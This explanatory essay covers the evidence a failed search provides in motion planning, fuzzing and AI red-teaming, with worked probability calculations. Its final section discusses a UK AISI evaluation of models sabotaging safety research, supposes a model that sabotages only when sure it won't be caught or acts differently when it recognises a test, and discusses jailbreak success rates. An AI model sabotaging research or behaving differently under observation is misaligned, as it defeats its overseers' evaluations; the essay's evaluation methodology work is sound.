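Planners of both kinds can be probabilistically complete, which *A Random Sampling Scheme for Path Planning* describes as being very likely to find an existing path, given enough time. That property alone doesn't determine how much time is enough, so it gives no detection probability for a search that stopped after ten seconds.

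### Which paths a failed search rules out

*Analysis of Probabilistic Roadmaps for Path Planning* (Kavraki, Kolountzakis and Latombe, 1998) analyzes how the chance of missing a path depends on the number of samples, n, the path's length, L, and its clearance, r, which is its distance from the nearest blocked configuration.

The bound follows from covering the path with about 2L/r discs of radius r/2, centred on points along the path at most r/2 apart. If every disc contains at least one sample, two samples in neighbouring discs both lie within r of the first disc's centre, and so does the straight line between them. Everything within r of the path is free, so the planner can connect the two samples. Repeating this along the path gives a chain from start to goal.

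The planner can therefore miss the path only if at least one disc is empty. In a unit square, each disc has an area of πr²/4, so n random samples all miss a particular disc with probability (1 − πr²/4)ⁿ. Adding this up over all the discs gives

P(miss) ≤ (2L/r) (1 − πr²/4)ⁿ.

In higher dimensions, the volume of a ball of radius r/2 replaces the area of the disc. For a path of length 1 and a 5% chance of missing it, the bound requires these numbers of samples:

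| Clearance r | Unit square | Six-dimensional unit cube |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 760 | 74 million |
| 0.05 | 3,400 | 5.3 billion |
| 0.02 | 24,000 | 1.5 trillion |

If a room 10 m square is scaled to have sides of length 1, clearances of 0.1 and 0.02 give a small round robot 1 m and 20 cm of free space on each side. In six dimensions, a planner that tests a million samples per second would need a little over a minute for a clearance of 0.1 and 17 days for 0.02.

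Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra samples than reducing the clearance. In the square, with r = 0.1, about 290 extra samples reduce the chance of a miss from 5% to 0.5%. Halving the clearance multiplies the required samples by four and a half in the square and by about 70 in six dimensions.

The bound also gives the detection probability d used in the formula for failed searches. After 760 samples in the square, d is at least 0.95 for any path with r = 0.1 and L = 1. If the probability that such a path exists was 0.5 before the search, it is below 0.05 after the search fails. For a path with r = 0.02, the same 760 samples give an upper bound of 79 on the probability of failure. Probabilities never exceed 1, so this bound doesn't show whether the planner would have found the narrower path.

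A failed search is therefore evidence only against paths up to a stated length and with at least a stated clearance. For the robot in the room, a correct report would be: "If there had been a path of at most 10 m with at least 1 m of free space on each side, this search would have found it with at least 95% probability." Reporting a 95% probability that no path exists would be wrong.

The calculation assumes that the samples are uniform and independent, and that the planner tries to connect every pair of samples up to 3r/2 apart. A roadmap planner that tries only a fixed number of nearest neighbours may skip some of these pairs, because in a crowded roadmap all of those neighbours may be very close. The bound is also cautious because it is based on one chain of discs along one path. A real problem may have many routes, so planners often succeed with far fewer samples. That is a reason to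 measure d on similar problems with known paths rather than assume it is high.

### Narrow passages

A path that is wide almost everywhere can still be hard to find. Suppose a path in the unit square has a clearance of 0.1 except on a stretch of length 0.04, where it is 0.02. Only four small discs are now needed, but each still covers just 0.03% of the square. The planner needs about 14,000 samples to reduce the chance of missing the path to 5%, compared with 760 if the narrow stretch were as wide as the rest. Shortening the narrow stretch would help very little, because the difficulty comes mainly from its width.

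Orthey and colleagues compared eight planners on six problems with narrow passages, running each planner 100 times with a time limit of up to 300 seconds. The two most successful planners solved three of the problems in almost every run. No planner solved the hardest problem, in which a snake-like robot with ten degrees of freedom has to crawl through a twisted pipe. Hundreds of failures like these on an unfamiliar pipe would not show whether the robot could get through.

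Some planners sample more densely near or between obstacles, where narrow passages are. This often raises the chance of finding a way through, but the formula above doesn't apply because it assumes uniform samples. The argument about the discs still works if the designer knows how likely a sample is to land in each one. A planner that draws half of its samples uniformly and half near obstacles needs at most twice as many samples as the table shows, and may need far fewer.

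Another approach is to track whether the search is still adding points to its roadmap. Sparse roadmaps, which Orthey and colleagues also describe, discard any new sample close enough to an existing point. If the planner adds no points for a long time, the free space is probably almost covered. By the rule of three, 1,000 discarded samples in a row suggest that less than about 0.3% of the free space remains uncovered. But each disc in the narrow stretch covers only about 0.03%, so the passage may well be in the uncovered part.

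### Proving that no path exists

More sampling can rule out narrower and narrower paths, but never all of them. To prove that no path exists, the planner has to search for a closed barrier of blocked configurations that separates the start from the goal. *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning* (Rath, Jindal and Thomas, 2026) proves that such a barrier is enough, because any path from start to goal would have to cross it and every configuration in it is a collision. In two dimensions the barrier is a closed curve, but for a six-joint arm it is a five-dimensional surface, which is why these searches take so much computation.

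A complete planner, which always finds either a path or a proof that none exists, is possible in principle. Orthey and colleagues mention Canny's 1988 algorithm, whose running time grows exponentially, and say that such methods were unsuitable for practical problems. Motion planning is also PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. As Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a basic logic problem takes exponential time, in October 2026, so hardness results that relied on it lost that support. P versus NP remains open.

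Recent barrier searches work at a limited resolution instead of guaranteeing full completeness. Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2025), in *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility*, divide the configuration space into a grid and first assume that every cell is free. They test random cells, mark the blocked ones and check whether the start and the goal are still in the same free region. Once the start and the goal are in separate regions, the blocked cells form a barrier between them.

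The search rarely has to test the whole grid. If an arm's second link hits a wall, changing the angles of the joints further out won't prevent the collision, so a single test can mark a large group of cells as blocked. For one four-joint arm, testing all 1.7 million cells took about 58 minutes, while the incremental search found a barrier on the same grid in 0.6 seconds on average.

In *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs*, Li and Dantam (2024) train a classifier on samples from a roadmap planner that runs at the same time. The classifier separates the configurations that the roadmap has connected to the start (or to the goal) from all the others, and the boundary between the two groups becomes a candidate barrier. A graphics processor then divides this surface into small pieces and tests points on it for collisions. If every point is blocked, the program reports that no path exists.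 Otherwise, it adds the free points to the planner's roadmap and retrains the classifier.

Rath and colleagues trace the boundaries of the blocked regions. If the start and the goal are in separate free regions, the straight line between them must cross the boundary that separates them, so the search starts from the crossings on that line. The method can also identify the obstacles that form the barrier. In an example with a two-joint arm, two round obstacles formed the barrier, and removing either one opened a path. This information is useful to a robot that is allowed to move obstacles.

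| Work | How it builds the barrier | Degrees of freedom | Time to a proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thomas and colleagues | Marks blocked cells in a grid | 3 | 3–5 seconds |
| | | 4 | 0.6–136 seconds |
| | | 5 | 6–364 seconds |
| Li and Dantam | Trains a classifier and checks its boundary | 5 | 8–22 seconds |
| | | 6 | 58–59 seconds |
| Rath and colleagues | Traces the obstacles' boundaries | 4 | Seconds |
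| | | 5 | Under 4 minutes |

The times in the first two groups are averages over 30 runs per problem. They can't be used to rank the methods because the robots, obstacles and computers differed. Thomas and colleagues used a laptop, while the other two methods ran on graphics processors. Thomas and colleagues also demonstrated their method on robots with six and seven degrees of freedom.

### When a barrier has a hole

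All three methods can produce a false proof that no path exists if their resolution is too coarse. A real path may pass through the barrier between two tested points, just as a robot following a path can hit a thin pole between two collision tests. Rath and colleagues warn that a coarser resolution runs faster but may miss narrow passages. Li and Dantam check the surface only at the points produced by dividing it, so they rely on that division being fine enough.

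Thomas and colleagues derive a limit on the step size of their grid. One step must not move any part of the arm further than the thickness of the thinnest obstacle or the width of the narrowest gap. This limit is hard to calculate exactly, so they estimate it. For a ball-shaped obstacle with a radius of 10 cm, their quick method gave a limit of 7.54 degrees, while a slower calculation gave 6.97 degrees. The quick estimate was therefore slightly too high, and the slower one may be too, because it uses only a random sample of arm positions. In their main experiments, they left some margin by using steps of 5 to 10 degrees where the quick method would have allowed at least 15.

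Their test problems show how easily a failed search can be mistaken for a proof. To establish that the problems had no solution, they ran standard planners on them for more than 30 minutes without finding a path. Yet they write in the same paper that a timeout does not guarantee infeasibility. The failed searches therefore don't prove that the robot can't get through, though the layouts may well make that obvious.

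Simplifying the robot's shape can also produce false proofs, because paths and barriers need opposite simplifications. If a slightly enlarged robot can follow a path, the real robot can too, but the real robot may still fit through a gap that stops the enlarged one. A proof that no path exists therefore has to use a slightly smaller robot. Li and Dantam represent their robots as sets of spheres, which they describe as enclosing the robot in one place and inscribed in it in another. Their barriers are valid for the real arm only if the spheres are inscribed. A program that searches for both paths and barriers needs two models of the robot, one too large and one too small, and may find neither a path nor a barrier if the real robot only just fits.

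These searches are also much too slow for a filter that has to decide within a tenth of a second. The filter can stay safe without them by treating an unresolved move as a failure and following the fallback. The searches are more useful when a robot has to choose between searching longer and changing the task, for example by moving a box first.

A barrier of this kind shows that walls and objects block every route to a goal, but a moving robot may have no fallback because of its speed, even in an open room. A simple calculation can sometimes prove that no fallback exists. Suppose a robot is heading at 2 m/s for a wall 40 cm away that blocks the whole corridor, and it can't accelerate in any direction at more than 4 m/s². It needs at least 50 cm to lose its speed towards the wall, even if it steers. No manoeuvre can prevent a collision, so further search would be wasted. Engineers who review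 a filter's interventions can use calculations like this to separate some of the justified ones from the false alarms.

### Searching for both witnesses at once

Li and Dantam's program searches for a path and a barrier at the same time and stops as soon as it finds either. They call it asymptotically complete, meaning that, given enough time, it returns a path or a proof that none exists. A roadmap planner alone would run forever on a problem with no solution. The two searches also help each other, because a free point that rules out a candidate barrier may be the one the roadmap needs to get through a narrow passage. Sharing these points takes time, however. In one of the five-joint problems, building and checking the barriers took 0.7 of the 8.4 seconds, and the remaining time was mainly due to the planner processing all the free points it got back.

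Neural network verifiers combine two searches in a similar way. One looks for an input that breaks the specification, usually by following the network's gradients towards a worse output. The other calculates outer limits on the output. If those limits don't prove that the specification holds, the verifier splits the range of inputs into smaller parts and tries again on each.

The function f(x) = x − x, for x between 0 and 1, shows why splitting the input range helps. Its output is always 0, but a program that treats the two terms separately can only show that it lies between −1 and 1. Four rounds of halving divide the range into 16 parts. On each part the limits are −0.0625 and 0.0625, which proves that the output stays below 0.1. Splitting six inputs this finely would produce 16⁶ parts, or about 17 million. Real verifiers calculate tighter limits and choose their splits carefully, but they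 can still run out of time on large networks.

Some parts of the range may then have neither a proof nor a counterexample, and the verdict for the whole property is "unresolved" unless the verifier has found a counterexample elsewhere. The failed attack is not a good reason to report "safe", since strong attacks also found nothing in Zhou and colleagues' 206 cases with planted counterexamples. Each search's share of the budget should depend on how likely that search is to succeed, but an unresolved verdict should always be reported with how far both searches got.

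## Interpreting a fuzzing campaign that finds no bug

A fuzzing campaign that ends without a crash does not prove that the program is free of bugs, but its record of what the program did on millions of inputs can be used to estimate how much behavior the fuzzer has not yet triggered. People already act on clean campaigns without such an estimate. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose fuzzer was part of a security certification for medical devices. The certification scheme set neither a minimum amount of fuzzing nor an acceptable remaining risk, so the researchers who ran the fuzzer decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

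Many modern fuzzers are coverage-guided. They start with a few sample inputs, such as small image files for an image library. The fuzzer picks one, changes some bytes at random, runs the program on the result and records which branches of the code ran. If the changed input reached a new branch, the fuzzer keeps it and later mutates it too. Testers usually also compile the program with a sanitizer, a tool that turns hidden memory errors into crashes the fuzzer can detect.

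Keeping inputs that reach new branches can greatly reduce the number of attempts a fuzzer needs. Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with a particular four-byte code. Random guessing would take about 4 billion attempts on average. If the program checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte reaches a new branch and the fuzzer keeps that input. It then needs about 256 attempts per byte, or about a thousand in total, provided that it always changes the right byte. If the program compares all four bytes at once, the feedback doesn't help because a partly correct guess reaches no new branch.

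### Counting behaviours as species

Crashes are too rare to measure progress. Böhme proposed counting the program's behaviours instead, as ecologists count species. An ecologist who traps insects in a rainforest won't catch every species, but the number of species caught only once helps estimate how many are missing. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an insect, and its path through the code to the insect's species.

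Suppose that a fuzzer has run n inputs and that f₁ paths have turned up exactly once. Imagine that the inputs had arrived in a different order, with some other input last. That last input would have shown a new path only if no other input took the same one, which is true of f₁ of the n inputs. The chance that the next input shows a new path should therefore be about

U ≈ f₁/n.

The algebra leads to the same conclusion. If path i has probability pᵢ on every input, the fuzzer discovers it on the next input only if it has missed it n times and then hits it, which has probability pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Summing over all paths gives the expected chance of a discovery, Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected value of f₁/n is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the same chance one input earlier. After a million inputs, the difference is negligible.

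This is the Good–Turing estimate. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts how Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German naval ciphers. The estimate assumes that the inputs are independent and that each path's probability stays fixed, but it requires no assumption about how many paths exist or how common each one is.

If 40 paths have appeared exactly once in 10 million inputs, U is 4 in a million. The next new path should take about 250,000 inputs, or roughly four minutes at 1,000 inputs per second.

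### What the estimate bounds

The same figure limits the chance that the next input exposes a first bug. Böhme treats a crash as a behaviour of its own, even on a familiar path, so an input that exposes a first bug also shows a new behaviour. The chance of a bug therefore can't exceed U, here about 4 in a million. (The rule of three gives a tighter limit on crashes, 0.3 in a million, but doesn't measure how much behaviour is still unseen.)

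The limit covers only bugs that the sanitizer or another detector can recognise. Böhme's example is an attack that grants a user extra privileges. A fuzzer might trigger the flaw and carry on because the program didn't crash.

U also does not limit the number of remaining bugs. If U is 4 in a million, there could be one unseen path that four inputs in a million would take, or 400 unseen paths that would each be taken by one input in 100 million. Any number of those paths could contain bugs.

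Counting behaviours also doesn't measure severity, because a harmless crash and one that lets an attacker take over the machine each count as one behaviour. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) uses different statistics for one version of this problem. It starts from the largest difference a fuzzer has observed between the program's behaviour on similar inputs, and examines the risk of larger differences if the fuzzer keeps running.

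Like the rule of three, U doesn't cover inputs that an attacker chooses. Böhme concedes that it is easy to write a program with a branch that random inputs almost never reach, but argues that typical programs aren't like that. This is a reasonable argument for accidental failures, but an attacker can read the code to find such a branch.

### A week of fuzzing an image library

Böhme ran the coverage-guided fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use, and found no crashes. After 12 hours, 447 paths had appeared exactly once in 63.6 million inputs, so U was 7 in a million. After 24 hours, 95 paths had appeared exactly once in 124.8 million inputs, and U had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

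AFL's own display would have suggested the opposite trend, because the time since the last new path was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark but 31 seconds at 24 hours. That time can change by a factor of up to 10,000 within seconds, while the Good–Turing estimate is much steadier.

Böhme also estimated how many paths AFL could ever find. The estimated number still unseen is roughly f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of paths seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. At 12 hours, f₂ was 70, which gives about 1,430 unseen paths.

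| Time | Paths found | Estimated total | Estimated share found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours | 4,944 | about 6,370 | 77.6% |
| 24 hours | about 5,090 | about 5,200 | 97.9% |
| 7 days | 5,392 | 5,408 | 99.7% |

Böhme concluded that the last six days had raised the share of paths found by only two percentage points, but the estimated total also rose. By the end of the week, AFL had found about 190 more paths than the total estimated at 24 hours. Measured against the seven-day total, the share at 24 hours was about 94%, not 98%.

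The estimate of U is more consistent with the later results. If the chance of a new path had stayed at its 24-hour level, the remaining 848 million inputs would have produced about 650 new paths. They produced about 300, as would be expected if the chance kept falling.

### Are the samples good enough?

In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) rejects this kind of extrapolation. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by taking two catches and counting the fish that appear in both. Spring argues that this method doesn't work for vulnerabilities because testers often can't tell whether two crashes have the same cause, and because fuzzing doesn't produce independent samples. On this view, a 300-hour run that finds no bug provides little or no evidence about what remains, and organisations should rely on fast patching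 and resilient systems.

Bugs are hard to count because crashes are hard to tell apart. This matters much less when there are no crashes, because the estimate then uses paths or branches, which the fuzzer can identify automatically. The lack of independence is a more serious problem, and it takes two forms, one that raises the estimate and one that lowers it.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) point out in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that a coverage-guided fuzzer's chance of finding a particular error rises as it collects inputs that reach deeper into the code. Estimates that assume fixed probabilities therefore tend to be too low, a problem known as adaptive bias. In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements after 10 minutes. The forecast for 15 minutes was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Böhme's forecasts made after the first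 hour were all within one percentage point of the actual coverage.

The other problem is that pieces of code depend on each other. An input that enters a new function may cover hundreds of branches for the first time, so if the tester counts branches instead of whole paths, that one input can add hundreds to f₁. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an invented example in which the hundredth input enters a long, rarely used part of a program. The number of pieces of code seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good–Turing formula gives 10.21, which is too large to be a probability.

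One remedy is to count inputs instead of branches. The estimate is then the number of inputs that reached at least one piece of code no other input reached, divided by n. The example has three such inputs, so the estimate is 0.03. In a real 24-hour run on FreeType, a font library, just 59 inputs accounted for all 425 pieces of code that had appeared exactly once. When the fuzzer ran the same number of inputs again, 58 of the new inputs reached code that the first batch had missed.

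Lee and Böhme tested the method on eight open-source programs, with 20 runs of each. They first turned off the fuzzer's coverage guidance so that the inputs were independent, then repeated the test with guidance on. For the guided runs, they combined their count with an existing correction for adaptive bias. This correction makes a separate estimate for each input the fuzzer has kept and weights it by how often the fuzzer mutates that input.

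| Program | Good–Turing error, no guidance | New method's error, no guidance | New method's typical overestimate, with guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQLite | 8.5 times the true value | 0.14 times | 2 times too high |
| FreeType | 3.9 | 0.20 | 10 |
| libxml2 | 0.7 | 0.11 | 15 |
| libjpeg | 2.1 | 0.46 | 22 |
| zlib | 2.6 | 1.5 | 600 |
| libpcap | 15.9 | 4.7 | 11 |
| JsonCpp | 1.3 | 0.94 | 680 |
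| libpng | 1.6 | 1.1 | 42 |

Without guidance, the new method was more accurate on every program. Most people run these fuzzers with guidance, and in that setting its estimates were still far too high on several programs, partly because the correction assigns a high chance of discovery to kept inputs that the fuzzer has hardly tried. An older correction counts only code seen once since the fuzzer last kept an input. Its estimates were too low, which is the more dangerous error, by a factor of at least 100 on every program and about 2,600 on average.

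Lee and Böhme also compared the estimates with the measured chance of finding a new bug in four programs with known bugs, again without guidance. The new method's estimates were too high by factors of about 40 to 350, and Good–Turing's by about 120 to 3,600. An upper limit should overestimate the chance, since most new code contains no bug, but errors this large make either number a poor estimate of the real risk.

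So Spring is wrong that a clean campaign provides almost no evidence, at least about the chance that the same fuzzer will find something on its next input. But a precise estimate from a coverage-guided campaign is not very trustworthy unless the tester has checked the estimator on similar programs.

### How much code the fuzzer can reach

Estimates of the total reachable code are less reliable. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* that existing estimators tend to be too low, and they suspect adaptive bias. One proposed remedy is to wait until f₁ has fallen to the level of f₂, when coverage guidance should have little left to contribute. By that rule, the 24-hour estimate for libjpeg-turbo came too early, because 95 paths had appeared once and only 42 twice.

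Attanayake and colleagues plan to test the rule by running the same fuzzer with and without guidance. If the rule works, both versions should give similar estimates at that point. Agreement wouldn't prove the estimates right, though, because nobody knows how much code is reachable in a large real program.

Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, therefore propose to generate artificial programs for which the true totals are known. They start from random grammars, turn each one into a program that reads text in that grammar, and add procedures that no input can reach. They will compare the true totals with the estimates from 12 estimators. On 32 real programs, they will check whether an estimate stays the same, as it should, when they group the same inputs into longer blocks of time. Both papers are registered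 reports, which set out a method before there are any results, so the accuracy of these estimators remains an open question.

### The exponential cost of new bugs

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, investigated how much adding machines helps when a campaign stops finding bugs. Their experiments used open-source programs and took more than four years of processor time. They ran the fuzzer LibFuzzer for six hours on each of 263 programs from Google's OSS-Fuzz service and on 25 benchmark programs with known vulnerabilities, and ran AFL on six other programs for at least four days each.

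They simulated the extra machines by dividing every time stamp by the number of machines, so with eight machines, a bug that took eight hours to find counted as taking one. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead, which makes the results optimistic.

In the LibFuzzer experiments, each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new discoveries, whether these were vulnerabilities, crashes or branches. Finding linearly more bugs in the same time therefore took exponentially more machines. Adding machines was more effective for finding the same bugs faster. For example, 512 machines took less than a minute to find the vulnerabilities in the benchmark programs that one machine found in 5 hours 40 minutes.

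A bug that one input in a million triggers usually turns up after about a million inputs. In a simple model, a program has one such bug, another that one input in two million triggers, another that one in four million triggers, and so on. Doubling the number of inputs then reveals about one more bug, so finding ten more in the same time takes 1,024 times as many machines.

Real programs don't always follow this pattern. On Wireshark, a network analyser, 64 simulated machines covered no more branches in 45 minutes than eight did. On libxml2, coverage growth sped up unexpectedly as the number of simulated machines increased, and a 90-day run showed two separate phases of growth. A period with few discoveries may therefore mean that the fuzzer has nearly finished or that it hasn't yet reached the next part of the program.

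### Detection probability depends on the method and the bug

Böhme and Falk's result also shows why a campaign has no single detection probability d. If each input triggers a certain bug with fixed probability p, then n independent inputs find it with probability

d = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

After a billion inputs, the probability d that the campaign has detected a bug is above 99.99% if one input in 100 million triggers it, 63% if one in a billion does and 0.1% if one in a trillion does. If the sanitizer can't recognise the bug, d is zero however long the campaign lasts.

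Changing the search method changes p. In Lee and Böhme's experiments on libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic, the average chance that an input reached new code was about 3 in 100 million without coverage guidance and about 2 in 100 with it. The measurement may explain part of that gap, because a guided fuzzer keeps returning to code it has just discovered, and each return may count as reaching new code. Even so, a day of fuzzing with guidance is clearly a different search from a day without it.

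A fuzzer can miss a bug even in code that it runs often. Suppose a program numbers the sections of a file with a counter that returns to zero after 65,535, and that this reset corrupts memory. The program runs the faulty line on almost every test file, so the coverage report shows the line as thoroughly tested. But the program runs the same code for a file with 60,000 sections as for one with 50,000, so the fuzzer gets no signal that it is getting closer to the bug. A person or a language model reading the source code could notice the limit and write a file that exceeds it, without first running the program millions of times.

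Suppose a team thinks there is a 30% chance that its program contains an ordinary memory bug and, separately, a 30% chance that it contains a counter bug like this one. A long campaign has a d of 0.95 for the ordinary bug and 0.01 for the counter bug. If the campaign finds nothing, then by the formula for failed searches, the probability of the ordinary bug falls to about 2%, but the probability of the counter bug falls only to 29.8%. A second campaign with the same length and d would lower the probability of the counter bug to 29.6% if it also found nothing. If the team instead did a code review with a 50% chance of finding the counter bug, and the review found nothing, the probability would fall to about 18%.

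## Interpreting a red-team exercise that finds no harmful behaviour

A red-team exercise that finds no harmful behaviour is a failed search, so its value as evidence depends on how likely it was to find such behaviour if the model had any. Red teams rarely know that probability. It is harder to estimate for language models because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time and may behave differently when it recognises a test.

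The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported finding no sabotage in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). The team gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. A grading model flagged a small share of the transcripts as sabotage, but people reviewed some of these and judged all the ones they reviewed to be false alarms. The team warned that a model might sabotage research only when confident of not being caught.

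Some red teams run a fixed set of prompts, called a benchmark, and count the harmful replies. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. Other red teams run an adaptive campaign, in which a person or a program reads each reply before choosing the next prompt. In the Institute's tests, which were adaptive, another model played the user and the computer system, and it could go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

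### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula that covers both kinds of search. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it elicits harm from an acceptable one. The second chance may be above zero, because a model that misbehaves very rarely may still be acceptable. If n independent trials are all clean, the likelihood ratio is

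Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

The new odds that the model is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. With one trial and q₀ = 0, this is the formula for failed searches, where q₁ is the detection probability d.

Suppose that an unsafe model responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable model to 0.05%. After 520 prompts with no harmful replies, the likelihood ratio Λ of unsafe to acceptable is 0.77. This lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to only 44%, so the test provides little evidence of safety. The unsafe model would pass the same test 59% of the time.

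If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same clean result gives a Λ of 0.07 and lowers the probability from 50% to 7%. Kaur calculates how many clean prompts different goals require when the acceptable rate is half the unsafe one:

| Goal | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut those odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
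| Pass an unsafe model less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is plenty for detecting harms that occur once in a hundred prompts but far too few for harms that occur once in ten thousand. How far the odds that a model is harmful should fall before its release depends on how serious it would be to release a harmful model or hold back a safe one.

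Kaur also compares finding no harmful replies with finding one, measuring evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. If an unsafe model gives harmful replies to 1% of prompts and an acceptable model to 0.5%, finding none in 520 prompts favours the acceptable model by about 14 to 1 (3.78 bits). Finding one is weaker evidence but still favours the acceptable model, by about 7 to 1 (2.77 bits), because an unsafe model should give about five harmful replies and an acceptable one between two and three.

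With 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a failure that points the other way only if the unsafe rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Below that range, the failure is stronger evidence. At 0.1%, for example, the failure carries 0.63 bits and the clean result carries 0.38.

This comparison assumes that some rate of harm is acceptable. If the question is whether the model can produce a particular output at all, one reproduced example shows that it can, and clean results from other attempts are hardly evidence against that.

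### Why a long campaign is one trial

A good campaign can provide much more evidence than a fixed set of prompts. Suppose an expert's campaign elicits harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One clean campaign then gives Λ = 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, or 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. A fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts to match it if unsafe models had a harm rate of 0.1% per prompt and acceptable ones 0.05%.

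The expert may have sent a hundred prompts during that campaign, but together they make up one trial. Each prompt depended on the replies to earlier ones, and the 90% is already the chance that the whole sequence succeeds. Counting every prompt as a trial would give a Λ of (1/9)¹⁰⁰, far stronger evidence than one afternoon of testing can provide. A second trial needs a different operator or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first. For the same reason, branches of one conversation in the Institute's tests are not separate trials.

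A red-team campaign that finds no harmful behaviour can be weak evidence of safety even if it usually elicits harm from unsafe models, because it may elicit harm from acceptable models almost as often. If a campaign elicits harm from 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five independent clean campaigns provide only 2.92 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. A single clean campaign would provide 3.32 bits if it elicited harm from 90% of unsafe models and no acceptable ones.

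Kaur chose these campaign rates to illustrate the formula, and nobody has measured them for a real procedure. Kaur also assumed the harm rates of 1% and 0.1%, based on sparse published estimates. The test set sizes are real, and the ratios and sample sizes follow from these inputs by arithmetic. Kaur's main measurement is how closely test prompts resemble real ones.

### What an attack success rate measures

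Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

Studies can fail the first condition by counting attempts differently. If an attack works on 1% of attempts, a team that tries each prompt once will report a 1% success rate, while a team that tries each prompt 50 times and counts the prompt as a success if any try works will report 39%. The second team's model is no less safe, and neither number measures how often the attack would work on an acceptable model.

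The second condition often fails because of the judge, which may be a person, another model or a simple text-matching program. The judge applies a definition of harm, and Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the definition itself may be poor. For instance, many studies treat any refusal as safe and any compliance as harmful, and a judge can follow that rule perfectly without measuring safety.

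### Similar prompts and repeated answers

The prompts in a fixed set are rarely independent either, because many are variations on a few templates. If a model handles one prompt in a family well, it will probably handle the others well too. Surveys have a standard correction for this, which Kaur applies to prompts. With m prompts per family and a correlation of ρ between results within a family, n prompts are worth about

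n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the 520 prompts in an AdvBench-sized test are worth about 153.

Kaur warns that putting this smaller number into the other formulas gives only a rough answer, and recommends a model in which each family has its own harm rate. If the true harm rate is 1%, the chance that 520 independent prompts would all be clean is 0.5%. For the families just described, the shortcut puts that chance at 21% and the recommended model puts it at about 8%. By either method, the test is much more likely to miss the problem than it would be if all the prompts were independent.

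Repeated answers to one prompt also form a family. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses in four cases out of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt as a case, anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2% of responses could have been harmful. The card doesn't give this per-response rate, which is the one users would care about because they receive individual responses.

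More samples per prompt can reveal failures that a few samples miss. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compares 5 samples per prompt with 150. For a Qwen model, 4,923 prompts had no failures in the first 5 samples, but 790 of them (16%) produced at least one in the longer run. For a Gemma model, 3.8% of the prompts with no early failures did so. The overall share of unsafe responses hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54% for Qwen and remaining at 0.63% for Gemma. Five samples per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the average rate on this test, but not to show that any particular prompt was safe.

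The effect can be much larger with more samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

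A language model judged these answers, so even rare false flags could inflate the counts. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would mark 63% of requests as having produced harm, even if every answer were harmless.

Refusals can also shrink the sample. Two of the models in the Institute's tests often refused the research tasks. A run that ends in a refusal provides little evidence about whether the model would have sabotaged the work, so it shouldn't count as a full clean trial.

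### Testing the search on a model with a known fault

The direct way to estimate q₁ is to run the same search on a positive control, a model known to have the fault. The Institute had no confirmed case of sabotage, which Souly and colleagues say made it hard to tune their grader. Without one, nobody can say how often their procedure would have caught a model that did sabotage research.

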